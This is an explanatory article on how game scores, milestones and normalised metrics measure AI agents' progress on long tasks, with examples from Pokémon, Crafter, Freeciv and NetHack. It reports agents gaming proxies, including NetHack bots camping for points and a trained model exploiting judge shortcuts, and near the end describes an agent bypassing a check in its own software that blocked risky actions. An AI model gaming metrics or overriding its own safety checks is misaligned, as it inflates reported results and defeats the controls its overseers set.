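# Game scores, achievements and milestones as measures of AI agents' progress on long tasks

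## What are game-based progress metrics, and why are they used?

A game-based progress metric is a number that measures how far an AI agent got in a game. An agent is an AI system that acts repeatedly in an environment, choosing each action based on what it observes. Researchers compute the metric from data the game already tracks, such as points, badges, levels reached and items made. Progress metrics are most useful for long tasks, which take hundreds to many thousands of dependent actions, because most attempts stop short of the goal and counting wins then gives very little information.

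In Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from 1996, the player travels from town to town, catching creatures and training them in battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, then competes for the title of champion. Suppose agents A and B each play for 20,000 steps and neither earns a badge. Agent A has crossed a forest and reached the first gym, while agent B picked up its first creature early on and has wandered around its home town ever since. A person watching would say at once that A did better, but an evaluator comparing several hundred runs needs a rule that gives the same answer without anyone watching. The rule also has to handle agent C, which stays on the first stretch of road, beats the same weak opponents repeatedly, and ends up with the strongest creature of the three.

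### Measuring a run that did not win

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that reach the stated goal, with no partial credit. All three agents get zero. A milestone is a named event in the game, such as earning a badge or reaching a place, which the evaluator records as done or not done. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 milestones on the way to the first Pokémon badge. A game score is the total points the game awards during play. Pokémon Red has no score, and the closest equivalent is the experience that raises a creature's level. A progress metric can use any of these or other variables in the game. The three agents might compare as follows, using invented figures.

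| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | No | No | No |
| Badges (of 8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Milestones before the first badge (of 13) | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Level of strongest creature | 10 | 6 | 19 |

The first two rows do not distinguish between the agents, and the last two rank them differently. The same problem occurs in real results. When Fujinuma and colleagues had language models play from screenshots, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6 earned the first badge. Kimi K3 got stuck around the point where a professor gives the player a Pokédex, the game's catalogue of creatures. A success rate for the badge would give Kimi K3 the same score as an agent that never left the bedroom where the game begins.

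Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, give two reasons for scoring progress in their benchmark of 180 arcade-style tasks. Some games have no single end goal, and where there is one, a pass-or-fail score cannot distinguish between agents if hardly any of them reach it. Their 13 models averaged between 1.51 and 16.62 on a scale of 0 to 100 while the games ran in real time. The highest average was eleven times the lowest, but a count of completed tasks would probably have hidden most of that difference. Evaluators of office and programming agents face the same problem. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that work at a computer's command line, notes that an agent that fails a task may still have finished some of its sub-tasks, and that credit for these separates an agent that nearly finishes from one that makes little progress.

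Many benchmarks report both success and partial progress. For its Minecraft tasks, *EvolvingBrain* (2026) counts a success when the agent's inventory contains the required quantity of the required item, and otherwise gives partial credit for useful intermediate items. Success remains the primary measure. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a success rate with a progress figure between 0 and 1 for each of 170 tasks in browser games. These figures are state-verified, meaning that a program computes them from the game's internal variables, without using screen images or anyone's judgment.

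A harness is the software that supplies a model with observations, memory, tools and controls while it plays a game. A language model cannot press a game's buttons without one, so any progress measure reflects the model and the harness together. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model of that name, describes a run of Pokémon Blue in which an independent developer, Joel Zhang, modified the harness as difficulties arose. A milestone reached late in such a run may be partly due to the developer's changes.

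### Signals for training and signals for evaluation

In reinforcement learning, an agent plays and collects reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make the actions that came before a high reward more likely. This process trains the agent to maximise reward, which may or may not be the number that evaluators report afterwards. Bista (2026) distinguishes the two in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*: "A reward is a training signal. A metric is an evaluation claim."

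The same quantity can be fairly safe as a metric and unsafe as a reward. In Pokémon Red, the road to the first gym is full of battles, so agents that travel far usually have stronger creatures. An evaluator who ranked agents by creature level would be right about A and B but wrong about C. Agents like C are presumably rare if nobody has trained the agents to raise levels. But if level becomes the reward, training will favour agents that happen to discover that beating weak opponents close to home is a steady and nearly riskless way to earn it. C's behaviour, which the metric misjudges, will then become the norm.

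*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which examines automatic scoring tools for language models as both evaluation metrics and training rewards, notes that accuracy in ranking whole systems does not always correlate with accuracy in ranking single outputs. Individual errors can cancel out when an evaluator averages over many attempts, but they are more likely to affect a training method that learns from the difference between one output and another.

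In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a case outside games. They trained a language model to answer medical questions, and a weaker model judged each answer against a list of criteria to set the reward. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, whose marks were not used in training, graded the model's answers to a separate benchmark. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept climbing after step 240, to 72%.

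Yang and colleagues base their argument on the shape of the two judges' curves, not the size of the gap between them, and they do not treat the stronger judge as ground truth. If the stronger judge were only too strict by a fixed amount, its curve would be lower but would not bend down while the other rose. Errors that shifted as the model's style changed could cause that bend, so they also examined the criteria that the training judge over-credited and found template-like shortcuts.

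A metric can also be sound for evaluation but nearly useless for training. Few people would object to badges as a measure of progress in Pokémon Red, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns one. The learning algorithm then has almost no way to tell which of those actions helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Designers therefore add more frequent rewards, such as a bonus for encountering something new. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) trained some of their agents with such a bonus. It would be odd to rank finished agents by this bonus, because it is meant to encourage exploration.

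*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards for training an agent to reach a high final score after 120 turns of Freeciv, an open-source empire-building game. The rewards were the final score itself, the running score on the game's scoreboard, and the predictions of a second model that had learned from replays which positions turn out well. In the training phase with 80 turns left to play, the predictions raised the agent's final score by 8.94 points on average, 77% more than the gain from rewarding the final score directly, which was the better of the other two. The final score was therefore not the best reward to train on, even though it was the measure of success. Over the full game, a mixture worked best, starting with one of the two simpler rewards and shifting to the predictions later.

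For language-model agents, the role of a game metric often falls between training the agent and only measuring its progress. The model may not have been trained on the particular game, but if its instructions explain what earns points, the metric can still influence how it plays.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of a goal that is rare, distant or hard to measure. Milestones and creature levels are proxies for becoming champion. Becoming champion is arguably a proxy too, if the evaluator ultimately wants to know whether an agent can carry out a plan over several days.

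Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In games, a marker tracks progress toward the goal only while the usual way of earning it leads there. Once an agent finds an easier way to earn it, the number rises without the agent getting closer to the goal. Researchers call this gaming the metric, and the term need not imply intent to cheat.

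The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about schools in 1976. He thought that achievement tests may well indicate what pupils have learned when teachers aim at general competence, but that once the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching too.

A proxy can also mislead when nobody is optimizing for it. Liu and colleagues took pairs of positions from recorded play of eight strategy games and measured how often the position with the higher current score led to the worse outcome. This happened in 8 to 68% of pairs, depending on the game. In Freeciv under its default rules, the figure was 26% overall, but 55% in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. Choosing the higher-scoring position in that first tenth was therefore slightly worse than guessing at random. Part of the reason is that strategic investments take time to raise the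 score, so a player who is building for the future can have a low score for a long time. The outcome in Freeciv was the final score, averaged over replays, so the comparison tests whether early points predict later points. It doesn't test how well either tracks victory over the other players.

In NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game first released in 1987, score is only loosely linked to winning, and expert players can win while keeping their score as low as possible. Küttler and colleagues knew this but still recommended the game score for comparing agents, as "a sensible proxy for incremental progress", because it rises as an agent reaches deeper levels, kills enemies and collects gold. They also thought that training agents to maximise the score would probably not be enough to win the game. The score can be a useful measure of progress even if it is an inadequate training reward.

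### Why games

Fujinuma and colleagues list the usual reasons for using games rather than other long tasks: games are cheap, reproducible simulations with a clear ground truth, they have human baselines, and many of them require long-range planning with incomplete information.

The cost of testing agents in games varies widely. Pan and colleagues paid about one cent per short arcade task for their fast decision model and 51 cents for GPT-6.1-sol, a slower reasoning model. A complete play-through of a commercial game can cost hundreds of dollars. Even when testing is expensive, an agent that fails in a game damages nothing of value.

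Game tests are repeatable because evaluators control the program. They can fix the random seed and restart from a saved position so that another agent can try from the same place. Liu and colleagues checked that the same save, seed and actions in Freeciv reproduce the same state. Ouyang and colleagues can pause a game while the model thinks, so that slow and fast models face identical conditions. Whether to pause depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. In Pan and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6.1-sol beat a faster model in five of six game types when the clock was stopped, but fell far behind when the games kept running.

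Human baselines exist because people have played these games for decades and kept records. One public NetHack server, for instance, holds records of more than five million human games. A drawback of this popularity is contamination, meaning that a model was exposed to the test material, including walkthroughs, during training. Partly for this reason, Fujinuma and colleagues paired several famous games with obscure open-source ones of the same type.

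Finally, games already record data that can be used to measure progress. Ouyang and colleagues exposed 233 variables across 34 games, including score, level, coordinates, lives and checkpoints. A short program can use these to evaluate agents the same way every time. Few other long tasks record so much data, which may help explain why the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that evaluation is most standardised for bounded game playing and less settled for uses such as adapting a game to its players.

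### From Atari to language models

Early chess and checkers programs had little need for progress metrics because games were short and ended in a win, a loss or a draw. Points became prominent with the Arcade Learning Environment of 2013, which turned Atari console games into a test for learning agents, and with the work of Mnih and colleagues in 2015, whose network learned to play from the pixels on the screen. One Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, awards points so rarely that methods which did well on other games failed to learn it. Küttler and colleagues introduced NetHack as a test environment in 2020 and proposed its score as an interim measure because they believed a win was out of reach for the foreseeable future. In Minecraft, which many players don't aim to finish, the MineDojo and Voyager projects counted items obtained and skills learned. Language models then began to play whole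 commercial games. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours, and *Gemini 2.5* charts the run by milestone. In 2026 researchers tested models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without written instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. That year OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also finished Portal, a first-person puzzle game, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* put the token cost at $571.

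## How is the state of a game turned into a progress number?

A running game keeps track of hundreds or thousands of variables, and a progress metric reduces them to one number. The evaluator first chooses the markers, which are the game quantities or events that count toward the number. The evaluator then reads the markers, puts them on a common scale, combines them, and decides how many actions or how much time each agent gets. Several of these choices can reverse the ranking of two agents even if neither plays any differently.

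### Choosing the markers

The easiest markers to use are those that every successful player has to pass in about the same order and cannot lose afterwards. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameBench*, looked for such markers in popular games of the 1990s. Players of Doom II all have to clear the same 30 stages, however they explore and fight, and players of The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening all have to collect the same eight instruments. The strategy game Civilization has no such path, so its only checkpoint is winning the game, which makes its progress figure a success rate.

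The first marker also has to come early enough for some agents to reach it, because partial credit can't separate agents that all fail before that point. Zhang and colleagues ran seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on ten games, once each, and 67 of the 70 results were zero. A zero meant only that the model had missed the first checkpoint, which in Doom II is the end of the first stage. To tell the runs apart, the researchers then scored the opening minutes by hand.

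Some games have no single path. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, and defined 22 achievements in it. Some are independent of each other, such as drinking water and defeating a zombie. Others form a chain. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. An agent can do well by trying many things or by going far along one chain, and the evaluator has to decide how much each should count.

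### Reading them

An evaluator can read a marker most directly from the program itself. For GameWorld, Ouyang and colleagues added code to each browser game to send the evaluator a record of the game's state after every action, while the agent sees only screenshots. For a console game running in an emulator, an evaluator can read the emulated memory once someone has worked out where the game stores each value.

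These readings are exact and repeatable, but someone still has to choose which variable stands for progress in each task. In the sample record that Ouyang and colleagues print for a Mario game, one field puts the player 37% of the way through the level and another puts the player at 42%, though the sample may be only illustrative. The researchers chose their fields by hand, about seven per game.

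Matching screen images requires no access to the game's variables. Zhang and colleagues took online videos of people playing each game to the end, picked out frames that mark a checkpoint, such as the start of a new stage, and noted when each appears. From each of these frames they computed a perceptual hash, a short string of bits designed so that similar images get similar strings. While an agent plays, a program hashes every frame and counts the bits that differ from each stored hash. If fewer than 12 differ, the program records the checkpoint as reached. The agent's score for the game is the time in the video of its furthest checkpoint, as a percentage of the video's length.

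This works when the game draws the same screen for every player. After a player defeats a gym leader in Pokémon Red, for example, the background, the player's position and the text are always the same. It works less well when only a small detail shows the progress. The Incredible Machine, a puzzle game, marks a finished level with a tiny picture of a textbook, which barely changes the hash of the full screen. A health bar can change the hash too much, because an agent may reach the right place with less health than the player in the video had. A loose threshold risks false matches and a strict one risks missing real ones, so the researchers tuned the threshold for each game and used 6 to 8 bits for Kirby's Dream Land.

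An evaluator can also have a model judge progress from the screen. Ouyang and colleagues cite GameVerse, where vision-language models estimate progress, and FlashAdventure, where a computer-using agent checks milestones in 34 adventure games. This method requires neither access to the code nor reference frames, and the model may recognise an event that looks different each time. However, the model can misread the screen, and it may give different answers about the same frame. A faulty hash fails the same way every time, so the evaluator can find and correct the fault. Ouyang and colleagues regard both image matching and model judges as sources of noise that reading the game state avoids. That seems right when the state is available, but it isn't available for many commercial games.

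### From a reading to a fraction

A reading of 16 coins means little until the evaluator knows how many coins the agent had at the start and how many the task required. GameWorld's progress formula uses both numbers:

progress = (best score in the run − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The "score" is whichever variable, or sum of variables, the task tracks, and it need not be the game's own points.

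Suppose a task asks for 20 coins and the player starts with 4. Agent D collects coins until it has 16, then loses its last life. The game resets to 4 coins, and D has 8 when its actions run out. Its progress is based on its best score, so it gets (16 − 4) / (20 − 4), or 0.75. Agent E never dies and finishes with 12 coins, for a progress of 0.5. If progress were based on the final score instead, D would drop to 0.25 and rank below E.

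Ouyang and colleagues use the best score so that one early mistake does not ruin the score of an otherwise competent run. When an agent dies, the game restarts, the agent continues with its remaining actions, and its best progress still counts. However, an agent that repeatedly dies gets several attempts and is scored on the luckiest. The best score also ignores anything the agent later loses. It suits a task such as "get as far as you can", but the final score would be better if the agent has to keep what it gained, as when it manages a shop's money.

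GameWorld has 34 games with five tasks each. Ouyang and colleagues tested 13 models on these 170 tasks, each through one or both of two interfaces. In one, the model issues mouse and keyboard commands. In the other, it picks a named action such as "jump right", which a fixed program translates into key presses. Five models used both interfaces, making 18 model-interface pairs.

| | Progress (%) | Success (%) |
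|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (highest progress of the 18) | 41.9 | 21.2 |
| Human novice | 64.1 | 55.3 |
| Human expert | 82.6 | 77.1 |

Across the 18 pairs, progress ranged from 30.6 to 41.9% and success from 12.4 to 21.2%. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that agents often make partial progress without finishing. The gap between progress and success is 20.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 8.8 for the novice, which might suggest that agents are unusually likely to get close and then fail.

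A successful run should have a progress of 100%, so we can calculate each player's average progress on the tasks they failed. This is about 26% for Gemini 3 Flash, 20% for the novice and 24% for the expert. These averages are close, so the agent's gap is wider mainly because it failed many more tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks the humans failed were probably harder on average.

The human figures come from two postgraduate students in computer science. The novice had never seen the games or tasks, while the expert had studied the rules and practised the controls. Like the agents, both had a limit of 100 actions per task. The figures show that people can do much better than the agents under these conditions, but two people are too few to establish what a typical novice would score.

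To measure how much results vary by chance, Ouyang and colleagues ran the full benchmark ten times with two open-weight Qwen models, using both interfaces. The standard deviation was 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points for overall progress and 0.7 to 1.4 for success. Overall performance is therefore fairly stable, but the order of models with close scores can change between runs. With mouse and keyboard, the larger Qwen model scored 31.4% in the main results and the smaller one 30.8%, but their averages over the ten reruns were 30.4% and 30.9%. The top three models that used named actions were separated by gaps of 1.3 points, so their order could plausibly change too.

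### Using people as the yardstick

GameWorld's scale runs up to a target that the designers set. Many games have no natural target, and points in one game aren't comparable with points in another. Researchers who work with Atari games usually deal with this by reporting a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A result of 0 means the agent did no better than random button presses, and 1, or 100%, means it matched the human. Subtracting the random score matters because random play often scores some points.

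Hafner's figures for Crafter illustrate the calculation. An agent's return in Crafter is its total reward in one game, which is close to the number of achievements it unlocked. The average return was 2.1 for random play, 14.3 for human experts and 9.0 for DreamerV2, the best learning agent that Hafner tested. DreamerV2's human-normalised return is therefore (9.0 − 2.1) / (14.3 − 2.1), or 57%. Hafner also reports a Crafter score, which combines the achievements in another way. The scores were 1.6 for random play, 50.5 for the experts and 10.0 for DreamerV2, so DreamerV2's human-normalised score is only 17%. An agent's percentage of human performance therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

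The percentage, which puts random play at 0% and the human score at 100%, also depends on which human is used. Suppose random play scores 200 in an invented game and an agent scores 1,200. The agent is at 50% if the human scores 2,200, but at 200%, which looks superhuman, if the human scores 700. If the human scores 250, barely better than random, the agent's figure rises to 2,000%. In their 2015 Atari work, Mnih and colleagues used a professional games tester with about two hours of practice on each game, so "above human level" meant above that tester, not above the best players.

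In GameWorld, the choice of human player also changes the score, on a smaller scale. GameWorld gives no random baseline, but by simple division, Gemini 3 Flash made 65% of the novice student's progress and 51% of the expert student's.

A weak baseline in one game can distort the average across many games. If an agent scores 50% in nine games and 2,000% in a tenth, its mean is 245% but its median is 50%. For this reason, many researchers report the median or an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

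These averages can disagree even without an extreme baseline. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested agents made of two models, one that plans and one that acts. They used seven games from Procgen, a collection with randomly generated levels, and scaled each return against fixed lower and upper reference scores, using a formula of the same form as Atari's. With GPT-5.6-sol planning and GPT-5.6-terra acting, a method called HiPlan had a higher mean than the basic arrangement (20.6 against 17.4), but a much lower median (9.6 against 18.0) and a nearly equal interquartile mean (18.0 against 17.2). HiPlan evidently did very well in a few games and poorly in most, so whether it is better depends on what the evaluator wants from an agent.

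### What equal weights assume

The simplest way to combine milestones is to count them. *BALROG*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to the language-model benchmark of the same name, explains that the benchmark scores Crafter by the percentage of milestones achieved. An agent that unlocks 11 of the 22 achievements gets 50. BALROG scores some of its other games as all or nothing, so an average of 50 in those games means instead that half of the attempts succeeded.

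Counting gives every milestone equal weight. In Crafter, picking up wood adds as much as finding a diamond. An agent that finds a diamond still gets a higher score, because it must already have earned credit for the wood, the table, the furnace and the pickaxes. But the diamond itself, which may be the hardest step, adds only one of the 22 possible points.

Giving milestones equal weight also assumes that they are spread evenly over the game. Suppose an evaluator combined the 13 early milestones that Fujinuma and colleagues use for Pokémon Red with the game's eight badges and weighted all 21 equally. An agent would then have 62% of the total before it earned its first badge, only because the list describes the opening in more detail than the rest of the game.

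Weighting can also affect a score that combines several games. GameWorld averages over tasks, so its eight platform games together count twice as much as its four simulation games. Among the models that chose named actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third with 39.3% and Seed-1.8 fourth with 39.0%. If all five genres had equal weight, Seed-1.8 would lead by 37.4% to 37.1%. That difference is too small to matter in itself, but it shows that an average with no explicit weights can still give some genres more weight than others.

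Another method weights each milestone by the time a person needs to reach it. Zhang and colleagues write at one point that checkpoints divide each game evenly, but the scores they list mostly follow when the walkthrough video reaches each checkpoint. Clearing the first stage of Doom II is worth 0.8% of the game, and clearing the fifteenth adds 8.5%. In Kirby's Dream Land, the first of eight checkpoints is worth 4.8%, where equal weights would make it 12.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reached only this checkpoint across the ten games, so each got an overall score of 0.48%. Equal weights would have more than doubled that score, to 1.25%, for the same play.

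Time is a reasonable guide to how much of the game is left but a poor guide to difficulty, so a long, easy walk adds more to the score than a short, hard fight. A step that is quick for a person may also be very slow for an agent. In Link's Awakening, the models noticed that the door was at the bottom of the first room, then kept pressing "down" no matter where they stood. A person gets past that door in moments, and the first checkpoint, picking up a sword on the beach, is worth only 1.1%. The part of the game that stopped every model therefore counts for almost nothing in the score. For NetHack, *BALROG* (2024) instead bases its weights on the share of human players who went on to win after getting as far as the agent did.

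### Crafter's score

Hafner wanted rare, difficult achievements to count for more without having to decide in advance which ones were difficult. The Crafter score does this by using the agent's own success rates:

S = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of games, from 0 to 100, in which the agent unlocked achievement i at least once. The formula adds 1 to each percentage, takes the logarithm, averages over the 22 achievements, and then undoes the first two steps. The result is close to a geometric mean, which multiplies numbers together instead of adding them. The formula adds 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

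Suppose a game has three achievements. One agent has success rates of 90%, 90% and 0%, and another has 60% on each, so both have an ordinary mean of 60%. For the first agent, the formula takes the cube root of 91 × 91 × 1, about 20.2, and subtracts 1, giving a score of about 19. For the second, it takes the cube root of 61 × 61 × 61 and subtracts 1, giving 60. The first agent's score is less than a third of the second's because it never unlocks one of the achievements.

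The score thus favours breadth. Hafner argues that collecting a diamond 1% of the time instead of never is a meaningful improvement, while collecting wood 95% of the time instead of 90% is not. The formula counts the diamond improvement about 13 times as much as the wood improvement, whereas an ordinary mean would count it a fifth as much. The formula favours first successes so strongly that going from 0 to 1% counts exactly as much as going from 49 to 99%, which an evaluator who mainly cares about reliability would be unlikely to want.

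The logarithmic scale also makes the score sensitive to luck when there are few runs. *AutoMem* (2026), a paper on memory in language-model agents, evaluated Crafter over ten games. In ten games, one lucky diamond gives a 10% success rate for that achievement, which is already more than half of the way from 0 to 100% on the logarithmic scale. On BALROG's plain share of achievements, which *AutoMem* used, the same diamond would add less than half a percentage point to the average. Li and colleagues ran 1,600 games for each agent, enough for one lucky find to have little effect on either measure.

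The score also depends on whether sᵢ is a percentage or a fraction between 0 and 1. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game, gives the same formula but calls sᵢ only a "success rate", which a reader could take as a fraction. With fractions, the agent with rates of 90%, 90% and 0% would get 0.53, or 53 on a scale of 100, instead of 19, and most of the penalty for the missing achievement would disappear.

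The choice between the two measures can change which agent ranks higher. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 playing alone had a Crafter score of 4.73 and unlocked 18.1% of the achievements in an average game. When Kimi K3 planned and the older Kimi K2.6 acted, the score fell to 4.23 but the share rose to 20.2%, presumably because the single model had more success with the rarer achievements. Hafner found a similar reversal between two learning algorithms. PPO had the higher score, 4.6 against 4.3, and Rainbow had the higher return, 5.0 against 4.2, although the returns were uncertain enough that their difference may be due to chance. PPO occasionally collected coal and made stone tools, while Rainbow's successes were more basic, such as finding food and water.

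Because the weights come from the agent's own results, agents with different strengths are in effect scored on different scales. Unlocking an achievement one percentage point more often raises the score a lot for an agent that rarely unlocks it and almost not at all for one that usually does. Equal weights are cruder, but they score every agent on the same scale.

### Fixing the budget

A progress number also depends on when the evaluator stops the run. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20 times the length of the walkthrough, which allows more than 226 hours for Pokémon Crystal and about six for Kirby's Dream Land. They couldn't afford this, so they stopped runs earlier if an agent seemed to be making no progress. This saves money, but it can cut off an agent that would have recovered.

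GameWorld has a much smaller budget of at most 100 actions, each usually lasting between a fifth and half of a second. Since the game pauses while the model thinks, a full run covers less than a minute of game time. GameWorld therefore provides little evidence about tasks that take thousands of steps, though it is good evidence about how to compute progress.

Agents that take the same number of actions can still get different amounts of playing time. Ouyang and colleagues also ran a version of GameWorld in which the game continues while the model thinks. The larger Qwen model, choosing named actions, took 6.4 seconds per step, so 100 actions took more than ten minutes. Its progress was 34.0%, compared with 30.8% when the game paused. Thinking while the game ran should have been a handicap, but it also gave the agent far more game time in which to score. For this reason, they warn against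 comparing the two sets of results.

Budgets in Crafter differ even more. Hafner allowed up to 10,000 steps per game, *AutoMem* describes games of up to about 1,000, and Li and colleagues stopped after 160 actions. In the 160-action games, Claude Opus 5 had a Crafter score of 6.71, below the 10.0 that DreamerV2 reached in 2021, but this does not mean that DreamerV2 played better. One achievement requires the agent to eat a plant it has grown from a sapling, which according to Hafner can take many hundreds of steps to ripen. An agent limited to 160 actions will probably never unlock it, and without it, even perfect play on the other 21 achievements would give a Crafter score of only 81.

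## What did NetHack show about scoring agents by points?

NetHack puts the player in a dungeon of more than 50 levels, which the game generates anew each time. To win, or "ascend," the player must find the Amulet of Yendor near the bottom, carry it back up and out through five very hard final levels, and offer it to a god. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of actions, and death is permanent, so a single mistake can end a game. Learning to win can take a person years, even with guides.

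A character's progress can be measured by dungeon level and experience level. The dungeon level is how deep the character is, starting from 1 at the top. The experience level also starts at 1 and rises mainly as the character kills monsters, making the character stronger. The game score depends on both, but depth adds little, with 50 points for each new dungeon level and larger bonuses only below level 20.

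Meta AI's post *NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* launched Küttler and colleagues' test environment. Because a win seemed out of reach, the post offered seven smaller tasks, such as going down a staircase or keeping a pet alive. Small tasks have problems too. One agent described in *AI Finds A Way* "found" a character called the Oracle by hallucinating it. Researchers mostly used points to compare agents on the whole game.

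### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The NetHack Challenge was a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Teams could enter hand-written programs, trained neural networks or a mixture. The organisers controlled each game's character and random seed. They ranked agents by their average number of ascensions and used the median game score to break ties. The agents played over half a million evaluation games without an ascension, so every team tied at zero and the median score decided the whole ranking.

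In the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge, the highest median score was about 5,000 points, while people who win the game finish with a few hundred thousand to several million. Hand-written bots took the top three places, and the best of them had almost three times the median score of the best neural agent. Some bots went more than 20 levels deep and passed 100,000 points in individual games, but most games ended early in the dungeon. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) concludes that no agent came close to winning the game.

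The organisers found that many entrants had chosen to "camp", staying on the early levels to kill monsters instead of going deeper. The scoring rules encouraged this because descending earns only 50 points per level. Earning 5,000 points that way would take 100 levels, about twice as many as the dungeon has. Nearly all of a good score has to come from something else, mostly kills, and monsters get stronger with each level down.

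Ranking by median score probably made camping more attractive. Suppose bot F camps and scores between 4,000 and 6,000 in every game. Bot G heads downward, dies with 1,000 points in six games out of ten, and reaches 30,000 in the other four. F ranks higher because its median is about 5,000 and G's is 1,000, even though G's mean is 12,600 and G has seen much more of the dungeon. The median doesn't reflect how well G's best games went, and those are the games most likely to lead to a win.

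The organisers still defended the median, because it encourages agents that do reasonably well in most games. They had doubts about scoring by points, because camping helped weak characters such as the Tourist survive but could never win the game. They called for a measure that better reflects progress.

Using the mean instead can let a few high-scoring games dominate the result. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn from experience. Six language-model agents each played ten games, wrote notes and tools for their successors, and repeated this 40 times. After ten rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 9,015 points, but three of its ten games supplied 69% of the total. The other seven averaged about 4,000. From then on, its average for a set of ten games ranged from 3,518 to 16,689. Each set used new dungeons, so some of that variation came from differences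 in difficulty and some from luck.

Claude Opus 5.5's average of 5,831 points over the last five sets is not comparable with the slightly lower score of the winning bot of 2021. Claude's score is a mean, while the bot's is a median. Singh and colleagues also always used a Valkyrie, one of the sturdiest characters in the game, whereas the 2021 bots had to play as other characters too, including Tourists and Healers.

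### Estimating progress from human games

Progress can also be measured without points. *Learning About Progress From Experts* (2023) trained a model on expert play to estimate how far along a game is, and used the estimates as a reward for exploration. *BALROG* introduced a simpler measure for evaluation.

Its designers started with records of human games, which show the dungeon and experience levels each player reached and whether the player ascended. For each dungeon level, they calculated what share of the players who reached it went on to win, and they did the same for each experience level. They then set the starting levels to 0% and ascension to 100%. An agent gets the value of its highest dungeon level or its highest experience level, whichever is greater. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, write the rule as a formula:

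progress = max( p_dungeon(d), p_experience(x) )

Here d and x are the highest dungeon level and experience level the agent reached in the game, and each p is the corresponding share of human players who won. The benchmark averages the result over several games.

The following figures are invented to show how this works.

| Level reached | Players who reached it | Players who went on to win | Value |
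|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon level 5 | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Dungeon level 10 | 3,750 | 300 | 8% |
| Experience level 8 | 5,000 | 300 | 6% |

The number of winners is the same in every row because nearly everyone who wins passes all three levels. One level is therefore worth more than another only because fewer players reach it.

An agent's progress is the higher of two values, one for its dungeon level and one for its experience level. Agent H reaches dungeon level 5, worth 3%, and experience level 8, worth 6%, so its progress is 6%. Agent J reaches dungeon level 10, worth 8%, but stays at experience level 1, so its progress is 8%. Agent K reaches dungeon level 10 and experience level 8, and its progress is also 8%, although it is much stronger than J and would surely have a better chance of surviving at that depth.

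An evaluator could instead estimate the chance of winning for each combination of dungeon level and experience level. But few people reach dungeon level 10 at experience level 1, so the estimate for an agent like J would be based on very few games.

Unlike points, the BALROG measure has a fixed maximum, and it rewards an agent less for repeatedly killing weak monsters. Such an agent can collect points indefinitely, but for most of the scale each new experience level takes about twice as much experience as the last. If an agent dies at a level worth 8%, it matched a group of people of whom 8% later won, which doesn't mean the agent had an 8% chance of winning when it died.

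### Agents that go down too fast

People who reach dungeon level 11 have usually gained experience and equipment on the earlier levels. Depth predicts winning largely because it is a sign of that strength. An agent that finds a digging tool can get just as deep while still weak, by digging through one floor after another.

In one of the games recorded by Singh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to dungeon level 11 while its character was still at experience level 1, with a maximum of 18 hit points (the amount of damage a character can take). When it was down to 3 hit points, it bypassed a check in its own software that blocks risky prayers, prayed for help, and died. It scored 576 points, 500 of them for depth. In a game nine rounds later, its character had a maximum of 94 hit points, survived a similar emergency by praying, and finished with 25,822 points.

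BALROG's rule would give the first of these games the full value of dungeon level 11, as if a typical human player had got there, which almost certainly overstates the agent's prospects. Despite its faults, the game score ranked the two games as most players would. It was also the more useful guide to strategy in this case. Under the strategy in its notes, the agent was to dig if it had a tool and otherwise to kill monsters and gain experience first. It mostly followed the second approach in the three high-scoring games after round ten.

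The rule also appears to give the same credit for depth in every branch of the dungeon, including the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that does not lead to the Amulet.

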